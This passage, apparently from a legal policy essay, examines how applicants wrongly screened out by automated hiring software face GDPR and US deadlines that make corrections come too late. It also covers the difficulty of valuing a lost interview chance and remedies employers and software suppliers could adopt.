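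The usual deadlines make this problem likely. Suppose an employer screens out an applicant on day 10 and signs a contract with someone else on day 42. She requests her data immediately under the GDPR, and the employer answers on day 40, within the normal month. If she needs two days to find the mistake and the employer needs two weeks to review it, she wins on day 56, two weeks after the other contract was signed. The American rule that employers must send applicants the report before rejecting them would help only if the employer then waited. The Act sets no fixed waiting period, and an investigation can take 30 days.

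Her loss is also difficult to measure. If the software should have put her among ten people invited to interview, and all ten had the same chance, she lost a one in ten chance of the job. Compensation based on that chance would be a tenth of what the job was worth to her, which may not pay for a lawyer. To show that she would have been hired, she would need information about the other nine.

Employers could avoid some of this by telling people promptly when software has screened them out and allowing a few days for corrections before interviews start. Correcting a mistake at that stage would only mean adding someone to the shortlist, which is far easier than reopening a completed hiring process. If the post has already been filled, the employer could still offer an interview for the next similar vacancy.

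A late correction is more useful if the supplier uses the same stored information for other employers. Removing a wrong job title from the supplier's records would not get the applicant the post she lost, but it could stop the mistake from counting against her next application.
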